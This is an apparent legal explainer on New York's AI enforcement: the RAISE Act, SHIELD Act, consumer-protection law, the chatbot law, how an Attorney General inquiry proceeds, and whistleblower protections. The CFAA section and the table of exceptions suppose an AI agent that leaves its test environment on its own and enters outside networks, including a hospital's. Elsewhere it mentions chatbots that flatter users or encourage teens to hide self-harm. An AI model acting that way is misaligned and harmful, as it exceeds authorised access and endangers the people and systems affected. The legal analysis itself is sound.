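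The total penalty may be higher. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to "publish or transmit" a document the Act requires, and Pozza and colleagues read this as including the disclosure statement. The registration section supports their reading, since its penalties apply in addition to any others under the Act. On that reading, a late registration could also count as a first violation, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

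A report can reach the Attorney General through DIGIT as well as through her own portal. The Act requires DIGIT to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and its text doesn't bar employees from using it. DIGIT must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It must also consider passing incident reports and internal-risk summaries to the Attorney General where appropriate. If an employee has separately reported the same event through the portal, the Attorney General's office can compare the two accounts.

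Incident reports that developers file with DIGIT are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, so journalists and competitors cannot use that law to get them. The exemption does not prevent the Attorney General from obtaining them.

### The SHIELD Act

Since March 2020, the SHIELD Act has required companies to protect New Yorkers' private information with reasonable safeguards. Examples in the act include putting someone in charge of security, training staff, choosing vendors that can protect data, testing key controls, and erasing information the business no longer needs. A company can violate this duty even if no breach has occurred. The Attorney General can seek an injunction and up to $5,000 per violation, but private individuals cannot sue over the security duty.

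If a company knowingly or recklessly fails to notify residents of a breach, a court can impose a separate penalty of $5,000 or up to $20 for each missed notice, whichever is greater. The per-notice total is capped at $250,000, which a company could reach at 12,500 missed notices.

Old chat logs that engineers kept for possible use in training may be an AI company's weak point. Useful evidence from an insider could include a security test that management ignored, a deletion request that nobody acted on, or a list of contractors who kept access after their projects ended.

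The SHIELD Act does not protect model weights. If an intruder copies a lab's most powerful model but no private information about people, the lab may have a serious safety problem without having violated the SHIELD Act. The RAISE Act would matter more in that case, because it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer secures the weights of unreleased models.

### Fraud and consumer protection powers

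Section 349 of the General Business Law already lets the Attorney General pursue a company for making false safety claims, such as promising tests that an insider can show it never ran.

The February 2026 expansion may cover more conduct, because "unfair" and "abusive" practices need not deceive anyone. As Skadden explains, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of, for example, a person's lack of understanding of the product's material risks. Only the Attorney General can enforce these two prohibitions, though consumers can still sue over deception.

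The word "likely" could let the Attorney General act on an AI safety risk before anyone is hurt. Suppose a company's own tests show that its chatbot gives dangerous dosage advice in one conversation out of 200, and the company releases it to the public without a fix. The Attorney General could argue that the release is unfair even if no advertisement was false. The test results would be central to her case, and they might exist only inside the company.

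The same theory would be much harder to use against a lab that builds a model its staff consider a threat to humanity. The lab would argue that the injury is speculative and that the product's benefits outweigh the risk. Skadden lists the Attorney General's examples of unfair and abusive practices, which include hidden car dealer fees and health insurers whose directories name doctors who do not take the insurance. These examples have little in common with frontier AI. Skadden expects New York courts to look to decisions in other states, especially California and Nevada.

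The maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation or, if the violation is willful, $15,000 or three times the restitution, whichever is greater. These amounts are smaller than the RAISE Act's, but the total could be larger if a court found many violations. If it counted each of a startup's 5,000 New York subscribers as a separate violation, the maximum at $5,000 each would be $25 million, more than three times the maximum for three RAISE Act violations. A judge could count fewer violations or award less than the maximum.

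Companies have a complete defense if federal rules cover the practice and they comply with those rules. This defense may seldom help with frontier safety, where federal rules are sparse. When Davis Polk wrote about the RAISE Act, it noted that there was no federal standard for reporting AI incidents.

Under section 63(12), fraud or illegality that affects more than one person can count as repeated. The section lets the office seek an injunction, restitution and damages, but sets no penalty per violation. A worker's most useful evidence of a pattern may be several releases with the same false claim, or a policy document showing that the conduct was routine.

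Other states are already using consumer protection law against AI companies. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press).

### Federal law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. Federal prosecutors bring criminal cases under it, and some victims can sue for their losses. The Act does not give state attorneys general a general power to enforce it, but the alert placed violations of it within the office's civil authority, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*. The office would most likely rely on section 63(12), using the federal violation as the "illegality" needed to seek state remedies.

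The law punishes intentional or knowing access to a computer without authorization, so an AI agent's conduct is hard to classify. The case would be fairly ordinary if engineers told an agent to break into a competitor's server. But if the agent left its test environment on its own and entered someone else's network, the company would argue that no person intended the access.

Internal records could weaken that argument. Suppose the agent entered outside systems in March, engineers wrote up the problem, and the company repeated the test in April with the same internet access. The March write-up would help show that the company knew what was likely to happen, but it would not prove intent by itself. Courts have also had little chance to decide how this law applies to autonomous agents.

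### The chatbot law signed in October 2026

The new chatbot law applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, not just apps that play a friend or partner. Its text appears in a second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The law exempts tools limited to purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and a business's internal systems.

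The law lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. Among other things, a chatbot may not tell a child that it is human, flatter the child, encourage secrecy, or produce sexually explicit material. It also may not use health information that the child shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, criticized the categories as broad and partly undefined. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) quotes her as saying it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

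An operator may offer the listed features only if the user is not a known minor and the operator has used an approved method to check the user's age. Because the law joins these conditions with "and", an operator that offers the features without checking ages appears to break the law even when the user is 45. Asking users to state their age is not enough to show that they are adults. The operator must offer more than one method, including one that does not need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the information after the check unless another law requires keeping it.

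Evidence from inside a company could include a design document showing that its chatbot remembers a teenager's depression from one session to the next, results from tests of how much the chatbot flatters users, or an internal estimate that a fifth of the accounts listed as adult belong to children.

The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution and the surrender of profits. She can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could cost a company more than the fine. The law does not define how to count violations. If each child counted as one violation, fines for 40 children could reach $1 million. The January draft, which the New York State Senate printed under the same title, would also have let injured people sue, but the enacted version leaves enforcement to the Attorney General.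 Her office must run a complaints website and can write rules that add to the list of unsafe features.

### What the office can enforce before January 1, 2027

Until January 1, the Attorney General can act under the SHIELD Act, section 349 and section 63(12), which also lets her pursue violations of federal law. She can also enforce New York's earlier AI companion law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, and which the October chatbot law leaves in place. The earlier law requires companions that simulate a human relationship to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

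The Attorney General cannot yet seek penalties for a missing framework, an unreported critical safety incident or a breach of the new chatbot rules. A model that a lab deployed in November 2026 appears to need no RAISE transparency report until the lab substantially modifies it, because the duty arises at deployment. But from January 1, the framework must apply to the large developer's frontier models, including those already on the market.

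A report that a worker files in December can still be useful after the RAISE Act takes effect in January. Suppose it shows that a large lab's website describes safety tests that the lab never ran. The office could investigate immediately for deception. If the page is still online in January, the office could also argue that the lab is making a false statement under the Act. The lab would answer that it made the statement before the Act took effect. The Act's text does not settle that dispute, but a lab can avoid it by correcting the page before the new year.

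## Whether the alert signals tougher enforcement, and how an inquiry runs

James was already investigating AI companies three months before the alert. On June 12, 2026, she sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, as part of an investigation by a coalition of states. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says she requested documents on subjects including advertising, user engagement, health data, minors, and sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter their users. OpenAI said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively. Scrutiny was therefore already rising, and a company can judge the risk better from the office's actions than from the alert's wording.

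### What the office has done so far

The clearest sign of tougher enforcement since September is the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Without that expertise, a lawyer may not be able to tell from a test log whether a lab skipped a step. The unit will also work on consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, so companies far below the RAISE Act's thresholds may hear from it too.

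The unit is not yet at full strength. It was still hiring when James announced it on November 17, about six weeks before the Act takes effect, and EconoTimes described Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, as its "incoming" leader. A new team will probably start with a few strong cases.

DIGIT's registration portal, which opened on November 10, is weaker evidence of James's intentions, because a different agency runs it and the Act requires registration anyway. It will still help her, because once other large frontier developers have registered, one that hasn't will be easy to spot.

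The office enforced the law broadly and often aggressively in 2025. Gibson Dunn reports a judgment of more than $1 billion in its merchant cash advance and payday lending cases, a $16.75 million settlement with a food-delivery platform over tips, and millions of dollars in penalties after data breaches. But the firm's review includes no case over how a company trained or tested an AI model. The closest matters concern product design. One is a settlement with a social app for high school students over age checks and privacy, and the other is a continuing suit against a social media platform over features that allegedly addict young users.

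The office also settled with companies over allegedly misleading "net zero" marketing. Those settlements may be a better guide to a first AI safety case than any technology case, because customers can't check a company's emissions or a lab's safety tests. The office is more likely to pursue a lab that advertised tests it never ran than one that was reckless but honest about it.

Other states have gone further. On November 17, a month after eight of them sued OpenAI, news broke that California's attorney general had also sued the company, over deceptive safety claims and over developing models that could endanger the public. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct, such as polluting a river, that harms a right the whole community shares. A similar claim in New York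 would not require a false statement or an AI statute, but it would be risky. In 2024 a state judge dismissed James's public nuisance suit against PepsiCo over plastic waste.

In October, after the alert, James and other attorneys general asked a bankruptcy court to impose child-safety and privacy conditions on any sale of the chatbot company Character.AI. They warned that a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

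James does not appear to have publicly tied any AI case to a tip from the portal. That is weak evidence at most that tips aren't leading to enforcement, because a lawsuit need not mention the tip that prompted it, and an investigation that began in September would rarely reach court by December.

### What followed earlier alerts

After the crypto alert of August 2022, James sued the founder of the lender Celsius in January 2023, the exchange KuCoin in March, and the companies Gemini, Genesis and Digital Currency Group in October. Genesis settled in 2024 for $2 billion. But the office had been pursuing crypto companies since well before the alert, and Celsius had already collapsed, so James might have brought the same cases without any tips.

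In 2025 the office issued consumer alerts about algorithmic pricing, in which software sets a price using a customer's personal data. Gibson Dunn notes that the alerts preceded a disclosure law that took effect that November. By January, Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026) was reporting new AI proposals and consumer investigations by New York officials.

These two examples suggest that the office issues alerts about industries it is already watching, but they are too few to establish a pattern, and neither shows that an alert causes enforcement. A large frontier developer that makes detailed public claims about safety should plan for an inquiry in 2027. The alert probably does little to change the odds of an inquiry for a small startup with no complaints against it.

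### Whether Washington could stop New York

Congress has not passed a law that preempts, or overrides, New York's AI rules. President Trump's December 11, 2025 executive order against state AI laws relies instead on lawsuits by an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. The consultancy ML Strategies wrote in early 2026 that the task force existed but had given no public sign of bringing a case.

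Since then, the dispute has mainly centered on Colorado. Addicting Info's October explainer, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, describes a court fight over the state's AI law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July singled out the same law for its ban on "algorithmic discrimination", although Colorado had already repealed it. The RAISE Act instead concerns disclosure and catastrophic risk, so objections to Colorado's law would not fully apply to it. StateScoop's November account of the federal dispute mentions no lawsuit against the RAISE Act.

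Congress is the bigger threat to the Act. In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft appears to be the Great American AI Act, which still had not been formally introduced in mid-November, according to StateScoop. If Congress passed that wording, New York would probably have to stop enforcing most of the RAISE Act. Section 349 and the SHIELD Act would be much less likely to be blocked, because they apply to every kind of business. New York's chatbot law would be harder to classify because it regulates what a product does with children rather than how a developer builds the model.

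The White House was also negotiating with Congress in June, offering to support a child online safety bill in return for limits on state AI laws. Its own framework would preserve state powers over fraud, child protection and consumer protection. Tech Times pointed out that those powers could be of little use if the final text treated any investigation of a model's behavior as a forbidden AI rule. James's subpoena to OpenAI would be hard to classify because it covers both ordinary advertising and sycophancy.

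State officials from both parties have resisted federal preemption of state AI laws. James led a campaign against it with the attorneys general of North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). The coalition included 36 attorneys general, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*. Six months after the executive order, states were regulating AI more, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

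Even if Congress preempts the RAISE Act, James could probably still sue over a false safety claim, so it is unwise for a company to postpone its RAISE Act work in the hope of that.

### The tip and the first assessment

In the earlier example, a large lab's framework promises four weeks of testing, but the lab ran only one. In January 2027, an engineer uploads the test schedule for the lab's newest model to the portal.

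The office's lawyers would probably begin by checking what they can without contacting the lab. They can read the framework and the model's transparency report, ask DIGIT for anything the lab has filed, and send the engineer questions through the portal. They need to know whether the schedule is genuine, whether the lab followed it, which law the shortfall might violate, and whether that law applies to the lab. The office may not pursue a tip further if the evidence is weak or a different agency is better placed to act.

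The lab usually knows nothing at this stage, so it can only prepare. It should decide who receives legal mail, who can suspend automatic deletion and which outside lawyer to call. It should also compare its public safety claims with its internal records. If it finds the missing three weeks itself, it can correct the public record before anyone asks.

If managers suspect that someone has gone to the Attorney General, they should not try to find out who. A search for the source can lead to a retaliation claim that is easier to prove than the original complaint.

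### An informal letter

The office sometimes starts with a letter rather than a subpoena. In late 2025, James and 41 other attorneys general wrote to major technology companies about the dangers of chatbots to children and vulnerable users (Werner, 2025, *Bipartisan Group of Attorneys General Urges Big Tech to Add Safeguards*). The recipients included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The letter asked them to arrange meetings and commit to changes by January 16, 2026, according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*. It also complained about sycophantic outputs, which James raised again in her subpoena to OpenAI five months after that deadline. The letter may not have led directly to the subpoena, but a company that receives such a letter should assume that the office will remember how it responded.

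The office can also send much blunter letters. In 2025 its cease-and-desist letters effectively shut down 26 alleged online "sweepstakes casino" operations in New York, according to Gibson Dunn.

A letter that only asks for information doesn't compel an answer, but ignoring it makes a subpoena more likely. The company should acknowledge it promptly, have a lawyer ask what prompted it, and check every sentence of the reply with the people who know the facts. In the example, a product manager might write that "all required testing was completed", meaning only that nobody had objected. If the office already has the schedule, it could treat that claim as a false statement to law enforcement, in addition to the testing problem.

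The autonomous-vehicle company Cruise made a mistake of this kind in 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and its report to federal regulators left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) uses Cruise and its owner, General Motors, to show how inconsistent records attract scrutiny. AI laws will increase this risk because they require more filings that others can compare with a company's public statements.

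### The subpoena

Before filing a lawsuit, the Attorney General can issue a subpoena under section 349 or section 63(12) without a judge's approval. A company that receives one must respond by the stated date, get that date changed or challenge the demand. Receiving a subpoena does not mean that the company has broken the law.

A lawyer for the company should call the Attorney General's office within a few days of receiving the request. A request for "all documents concerning model safety" could cover most of a frontier lab's records, and the office may not want all of them. The two sides can often agree on which employees' files to search, which months to cover and which documents to deliver first. In the example, the lab might offer the test plan, the results and the release approval within two weeks, then discuss the engineers' messages. It should put any agreement in writing, including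 a new deadline.

If the company thinks a subpoena is improper, New York procedure requires it to ask the Attorney General's office to withdraw or narrow the subpoena before asking a court. A broad challenge will probably fail. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), the state's highest court presumed that the Attorney General was acting in good faith and left little room to block a subpoena unless the documents were utterly irrelevant or the inquiry was obviously futile. An out-of-state company may have a better chance arguing that New York lacks jurisdiction over it, but it should raise that objection at the start, because cooperating without reserving the objection could weaken it.

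A company should not simply miss the deadline, because the office can ask a court to order compliance. That makes the dispute public, and defying the order can be contempt. Sending every file is also unwise, since the company may hand over customers' private data, trade secrets and legal advice that the office did not request. The company should mark trade secrets and ask in writing for confidential treatment.

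Other states may be asking for the same documents. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) puts the coalition investigating OpenAI at 42 attorneys general. The Wall Street Journal passage in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) gives no number. Even if only five states are involved, one person should keep track of every document and answer so that the company does not tell two offices different things. Stan's headline also mentions OpenAI's IPO filing, and companies that are selling shares have to decide what to tell investors about an inquiry.

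### Preserving documents

The duty to keep evidence can begin before a subpoena arrives. In *VOOM HD Holdings v. EchoStar* (2012), a New York appellate court held that a company must suspend routine deletion once it reasonably anticipates litigation. EchoStar, a satellite television company, had left automatic email deletion running for four months after VOOM sued. The court allowed the jury to infer that the lost emails would have hurt EchoStar's case.

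A portal tip the company doesn't know about does not start this duty. An engineer's written complaint that the company broke the law might, particularly if the engineer mentions regulators or a lawyer, and a letter or subpoena from the Attorney General almost certainly does.

The company should then send everyone who may have relevant material a litigation hold, which is a written instruction to keep it. It should also have technical staff turn off automatic deletion, because a server set to erase logs every 30 days will otherwise keep doing so. For an AI developer, the material may include test scripts and results, earlier versions of the model, system prompts, agents' activity logs, drafts of the framework, and messages on personal phones. In the example, deleting the exact version that the lab tested could make it impossible to show that one week was enough.

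The Attorney General generally has six years to sue under section 63(12), so a legal hold that covers only the past year's records may not go back far enough.

Preserving records for an inquiry can conflict with the SHIELD Act's duty to erase old private data. A company can isolate the relevant chats, restrict access to them and record why it kept them, but it should not keep every user's chats indefinitely. If the volume is unmanageable, its lawyer can propose a sample to the Attorney General's office.

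Destroying or altering evidence to keep it out of an official proceeding can be a crime. Even harmless tidying looks bad at this point. An engineer who clarifies a vague test report should save the changes as a new version and leave the original untouched.

### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The lab can withhold a lawyer's memo on whether one week of testing violated the RAISE Act, but it can't withhold how long the testing lasted just because it told the lawyer.

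Copying a lawyer on an engineering report does not make the report privileged. New York courts look at whether a communication is mainly legal in character. In *Spectrum Systems v. Chemical Bank* (1991), the state's highest court protected an outside law firm's report on an internal investigation because the firm had written it to give legal advice. A company that wants this protection should have a lawyer direct the legal inquiry from the start and keep the ordinary safety review separate, because engineers will need to share that review widely.

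Companies often lose credibility by claiming privilege over everything with a lawyer's name on it. They should list each item they withhold and the reason. They should also be careful about showing the office a favorable privileged report, because this usually waives the privilege, and other litigants may then be able to obtain the report too. If a worker has already uploaded legal advice to the portal, the company should object as soon as it finds out and ask the office to set the document aside.

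### Negotiation

Once the office has read the documents, it may tell the company what it thinks went wrong and invite a response. It may also ask for a tolling agreement, which pauses the time limit for filing a lawsuit while the two sides talk. Signing one can allow time for a useful discussion, but a lawyer should limit it to specified claims and dates.

A specific response is usually best. The lab could explain who shortened the testing, show what the remaining week covered, complete the missing tests and correct its public statement. If it has an innocent explanation, such as a published change to the framework, it should produce the dated record. A general presentation about its commitment to safety will not address the evidence in the engineer's schedule.

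The lab should disclose bad news before the office finds it. If a second model also missed its testing period, the office may treat early disclosure as cooperation, but it may treat the lapse as concealment if it discovers it later. The lab should fix the problem without waiting for a deal, though its lawyer will want to word the correction carefully.

### Settlement or suit

Many New York cases end in an assurance of discontinuance, a written agreement that the Attorney General accepts instead of suing. The company typically promises to stop a practice, change how it works and pay money, often without admitting wrongdoing. If the company breaks the agreement, proof of the breach counts under the Executive Law as initial proof that it violated the underlying law, and the company then has to rebut that proof.

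The changes a settlement requires may cost a company more than the payment. Gibson Dunn found that the office increasingly adds compliance monitors, industry bans, operational reforms and marketing restrictions to its financial demands. In data-security cases, the office consistently required a comprehensive security program with risk assessments, encryption and staff training, often under continuing oversight. An AI safety settlement might similarly require outside evaluators or regular reports on testing. Engineers should read the draft settlement before the company signs it, because a promise to test "every model" for four weeks could cover hundreds of small experimental versions, and the company would breach it almost immediately.

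If talks fail, a lawsuit can begin quickly. Section 349 has long required the Attorney General to notify a company and give it five business days to explain in writing why she should not seek an injunction. She can skip this step if she needs urgent relief and finds that notice would harm the public interest. Section 63(12) lets her apply to a court on five days' notice. A company that waits for notice before collecting its evidence will have very little time to do so.

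A public settlement can also prompt customers, other states or shareholders to sue. Shareholders are already suing over AI. Cooley cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than double the number in 2023. A company with good evidence may therefore prefer to fight, and the office does sometimes lose. In 2025 it lost an antitrust case against a national pharmacy chain on appeal because it had defined the market too narrowly. A case is easiest for a developer to contest when it depends on untested law, such as the meaning of "unfair" in section 349. It is much harder to contest if an engineer has given the office a schedule showing one week of tests when the company's website promises four.

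## Which workers and reports the law protects

If the lab identifies and fires the engineer who uploaded its test schedule, the engineer's main protection is Section 740 of the Labor Law, which lets workers sue employers for retaliation. An engineer who went straight to the Attorney General may not have met the conditions for that protection. In her alert, James also invites some reports that Section 740 does not cover.

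### Employees, former employees and contractors

Section 740 covers people who work for pay under an employer's direction and control, former employees, and some individual contractors. A lab's research scientists qualify, and so does a freelance red-teamer, someone the lab pays to attack a model to find its weaknesses. But the law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that a contractor must be a "natural person" without employees, so a red-teamer who hires an assistant may lose the protection. The statute does not specify whether a freelancer who bills through a one-person company is protected.

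An unpaid adviser probably falls outside the law, because the definition published by FindLaw requires "wages or other remuneration". An adviser who receives stock options has a better argument for being covered.

Employees of an outside testing firm who report a lab to James have no clear claim under Section 740, either against the lab, which doesn't employ them, or against the testing firm if it fires them to keep the lab's business. The section protects employees' reports to a public body or supervisor about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and their employer is the testing firm. Federal law may help if the lab is publicly traded and the report concerns shareholder fraud. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) notes that the Supreme Court has extended that protection to employees of a public company's contractors.

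Section 740 applies whether or not reporting is part of the worker's job. This matters for safety researchers, whose employers might otherwise argue that reporting a danger was routine work.

### Reasonable belief in a violation or a danger

The worker must reasonably believe either that the employer's conduct violates a law, rule or regulation, or that it poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Until January 26, 2022, a worker had to show an actual violation that also endangered the public, or else health care fraud, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021).

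The change extended protection to reports of financial wrongdoing. Fisher Phillips' *New York Employers Prepare Whistleblower Protections* notes that courts used to exclude these complaints because nobody's health or safety was at risk. An employee who reports that an AI company misled customers about its testing can now rely on Section 740 even if the product is harmless.

"Law, rule or regulation" includes federal, state and local statutes, executive orders and court rulings. The definition does not mention ordinary company policies. From January 1, 2027, however, a large frontier developer that ignores its own published framework will violate the RAISE Act, so an employee who reports this will be reporting a violation of law.

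New York's courts have applied the new test in workers' favor. In *Spiegel v. 226 Realty*, a hotel fired an employee who had complained about windows without safety bars, a blocked fire exit and missing construction permits. According to the opinion in Counsel Stack's *Spiegel v. 226 Realty LLC*, his claim would have failed under the old law because he could not prove an actual violation. An appellate court applied the amended statute retroactively and revived the claim in October 2024, according to Pospis Law's *First Department Reverses Dismissal of NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2024).

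A trial court followed the same approach in *Ophir v. Koneksa Health* in May 2026. Ophir had complained that a coworker spiked a woman's drink at a corporate event, and the company fired him less than a month later. The court refused to dismiss the case, according to Pospis Law's *NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim, Based on Termination Following Complaint* (2026). At that stage a judge assumes the worker's account is true, so Ophir still had to prove it. The court also took a broad view of what counts as the employer's conduct, since the alleged act was one coworker's and not company policy.

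Vague complaints are less likely to be protected. In March 2025 a Brooklyn judge dismissed the claim of a pharmacist who had complained about filling several roles after a colleague resigned. The pharmacist argued that the complaints were protected because the job involved public safety, according to Carter Ledyard (2025), the firm that defended the pharmacy. An AI researcher who complains only that the safety team is understaffed is in a similar position. The researcher would have a stronger claim after reporting that the team skipped a biological-weapons test because nobody was free to run it. Workers have to identify the practice they are reporting, but not the statute they think the employer broke (*Azhar v. BlackRock Inc*, New York Supreme Court, 2026).

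### Supervisors and public bodies

A worker can report to a supervisor or a public body. A supervisor is anyone in the company who directs the worker's work or has managerial authority to correct the violation. The head of security can therefore count as a supervisor when an engineer in another department reports a security failure, but a coworker without either kind of authority does not.

Public bodies include legislatures, courts, regulators, law enforcement agencies and executive departments at the federal, state or local level, along with their offices and committees. James's office, DIGIT and the New York City Council, where former AI employees testified in October, all qualify. The definition does not mention foreign regulators, newspapers or nonprofits.

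Section 740 also protects workers who threaten to make such a report, who object to the conduct or refuse to take part in it, or who give information to a public body investigating it. For example, it protects an engineer who refuses to write a test summary that they reasonably believe is illegally misleading, even if they report nothing to the government.

### The duty to tell the employer first

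Before reporting to a public body, a worker must normally try in good faith to tell a supervisor about the problem and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it. The statute sets no number of days. A week may be enough to restore a skipped test but not to rebuild a security system.

This duty does not apply to reports made only inside the company. As the statute is worded, it also does not apply to someone who gives information to a public body already investigating the conduct. So an OpenAI employee who gives James's office information about the subjects of its June subpoena may not need to tell a manager first.

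There are five exceptions.

| The worker need not tell a supervisor if... | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|
| There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety | An AI agent has entered a hospital's network and the company has not shut it off |
| The worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence | The supervisor has told staff to delete test logs |
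| The conduct could reasonably be expected to lead to endangering a minor's welfare | A chatbot encourages teenagers to hide self-harm from their parents |
| The worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to someone | The supervisor has threatened to attack a colleague who complained |
| The worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem | The supervisor who shortened the tests has rejected two objections |

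The exception for imminent danger does not mention the worker's reasonable belief, although three of the others do. A worker who skips the internal step because of an emergency that turns out to be a false alarm could lose protection, unless a court applies the same standard to that exception. At AI companies, the exception for cases where a supervisor already knows will probably come up most often, since managers usually know about disputes over testing.

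### What counts as retaliation, and what it can cost

Retaliation includes firing, suspending or demoting a worker, and threatening to do so. The definition also covers penalizing or discriminating against a worker "in any other manner", which could include taking away a researcher's project or access to computing power. It extends to acts that would damage a former employee's current or future employment, such as warning a new employer about them. Threatening to report the suspected immigration status of a worker or a family member is also retaliation, which matters to researchers on work visas.

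The worker must show that the employer acted because of the report or other protected conduct. An employer has a defense if it acted on other grounds. Timing is often the main evidence. Ophir's dismissal came within a month. In the New York state court case *Irrera v. Bernstein Equity Partners, LLC* (2025), by contrast, the employer argued that an eight-month gap left no causal connection.

A worker can sue within two years of the retaliation and ask for a jury trial. The court can order the company to stop retaliating and to give the worker the old job back, or award future pay instead. It can also restore benefits and seniority, and award lost pay, legal costs and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. If the violation was willful, malicious or wanton, the court can add punitive damages.

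A large lab could owe far more in lost pay than the civil penalty. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and spends 18 months out of work loses $600,000 in salary. The statute also allows compensation for "other remuneration", so the engineer could try to recover lost stock awards. But a court can make the worker pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

Every employer must post a notice of these rights where staff and job applicants will easily see it. A company with a New York office can check its notices in an afternoon.

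### The employee protections that never became part of the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Nothing in its final text (sections 1420 to 1429 in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) prohibits retaliation against employees.

The original March 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers and their contractors from blocking or punishing certain disclosures by employees to the developer or the Attorney General. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", even if the developer was complying with the law. The protections would also have covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. No one would have had to tell the employer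 first. An employer that retaliated could have owed the employee up to $10,000 per violation.

The first revision, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--A*, kept this section, but the second, S. 6953-B, dropped it. Hochul signed the second revision, so the protections never became law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) correctly says that the final Act lacks them, but wrongly says that the March 2026 amendments removed them.

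Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, said his office believed existing New York Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). That is largely true for paid employees, since Section 740 also covers dangers that break no law and lets workers report to many more public bodies. The loss of the bill's whistleblower protections matters more to unpaid advisers, contractors who have their own staff, and employees who would rather go to the Attorney General first.

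Several summaries still describe the dropped section as law. An article in the National Law Review lists a ban on retaliation among the Act's provisions, and law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* mentions safeguards for workers who raise safety concerns in good faith. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) includes whistleblower protections in its account of the final amendments. An engineer who relies on one of these summaries might skip the internal report that Section 740 normally requires, and so lose protection. A company that copies one into its handbook would misinform its staff.

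The Act leaves Section 740 in place and adds to the violations that workers can report under it. From January 1, an employee who reasonably believes that a developer has violated the Act can report the suspected violation to DIGIT or James under Section 740. The employee must first tell a supervisor unless an exception applies.

### California's frontier AI law

California has whistleblower protections specifically for frontier AI, but they cover fewer people than Section 740 does. The main ones apply to a "covered employee", which the state's Labor Code (as published by FindLaw) defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The research organization LawAI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors are excluded,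 although frontier companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

A covered employee can report a violation of California's frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. California defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as the RAISE Act does. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold of more than 50, and that a cyberattack of any size would not qualify if a human directed the model to commit it.

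Section 740 has no such threshold. LawAI also reads it as covering significant harm to even one person, but that is less certain because the danger must be to "public" health or safety.

California employees outside the covered group can use the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law. For example, a salesperson at a San Francisco lab could use it to report that the lab never published a required transparency report, but neither California provision would protect them if they reported a dangerous but lawful experiment.

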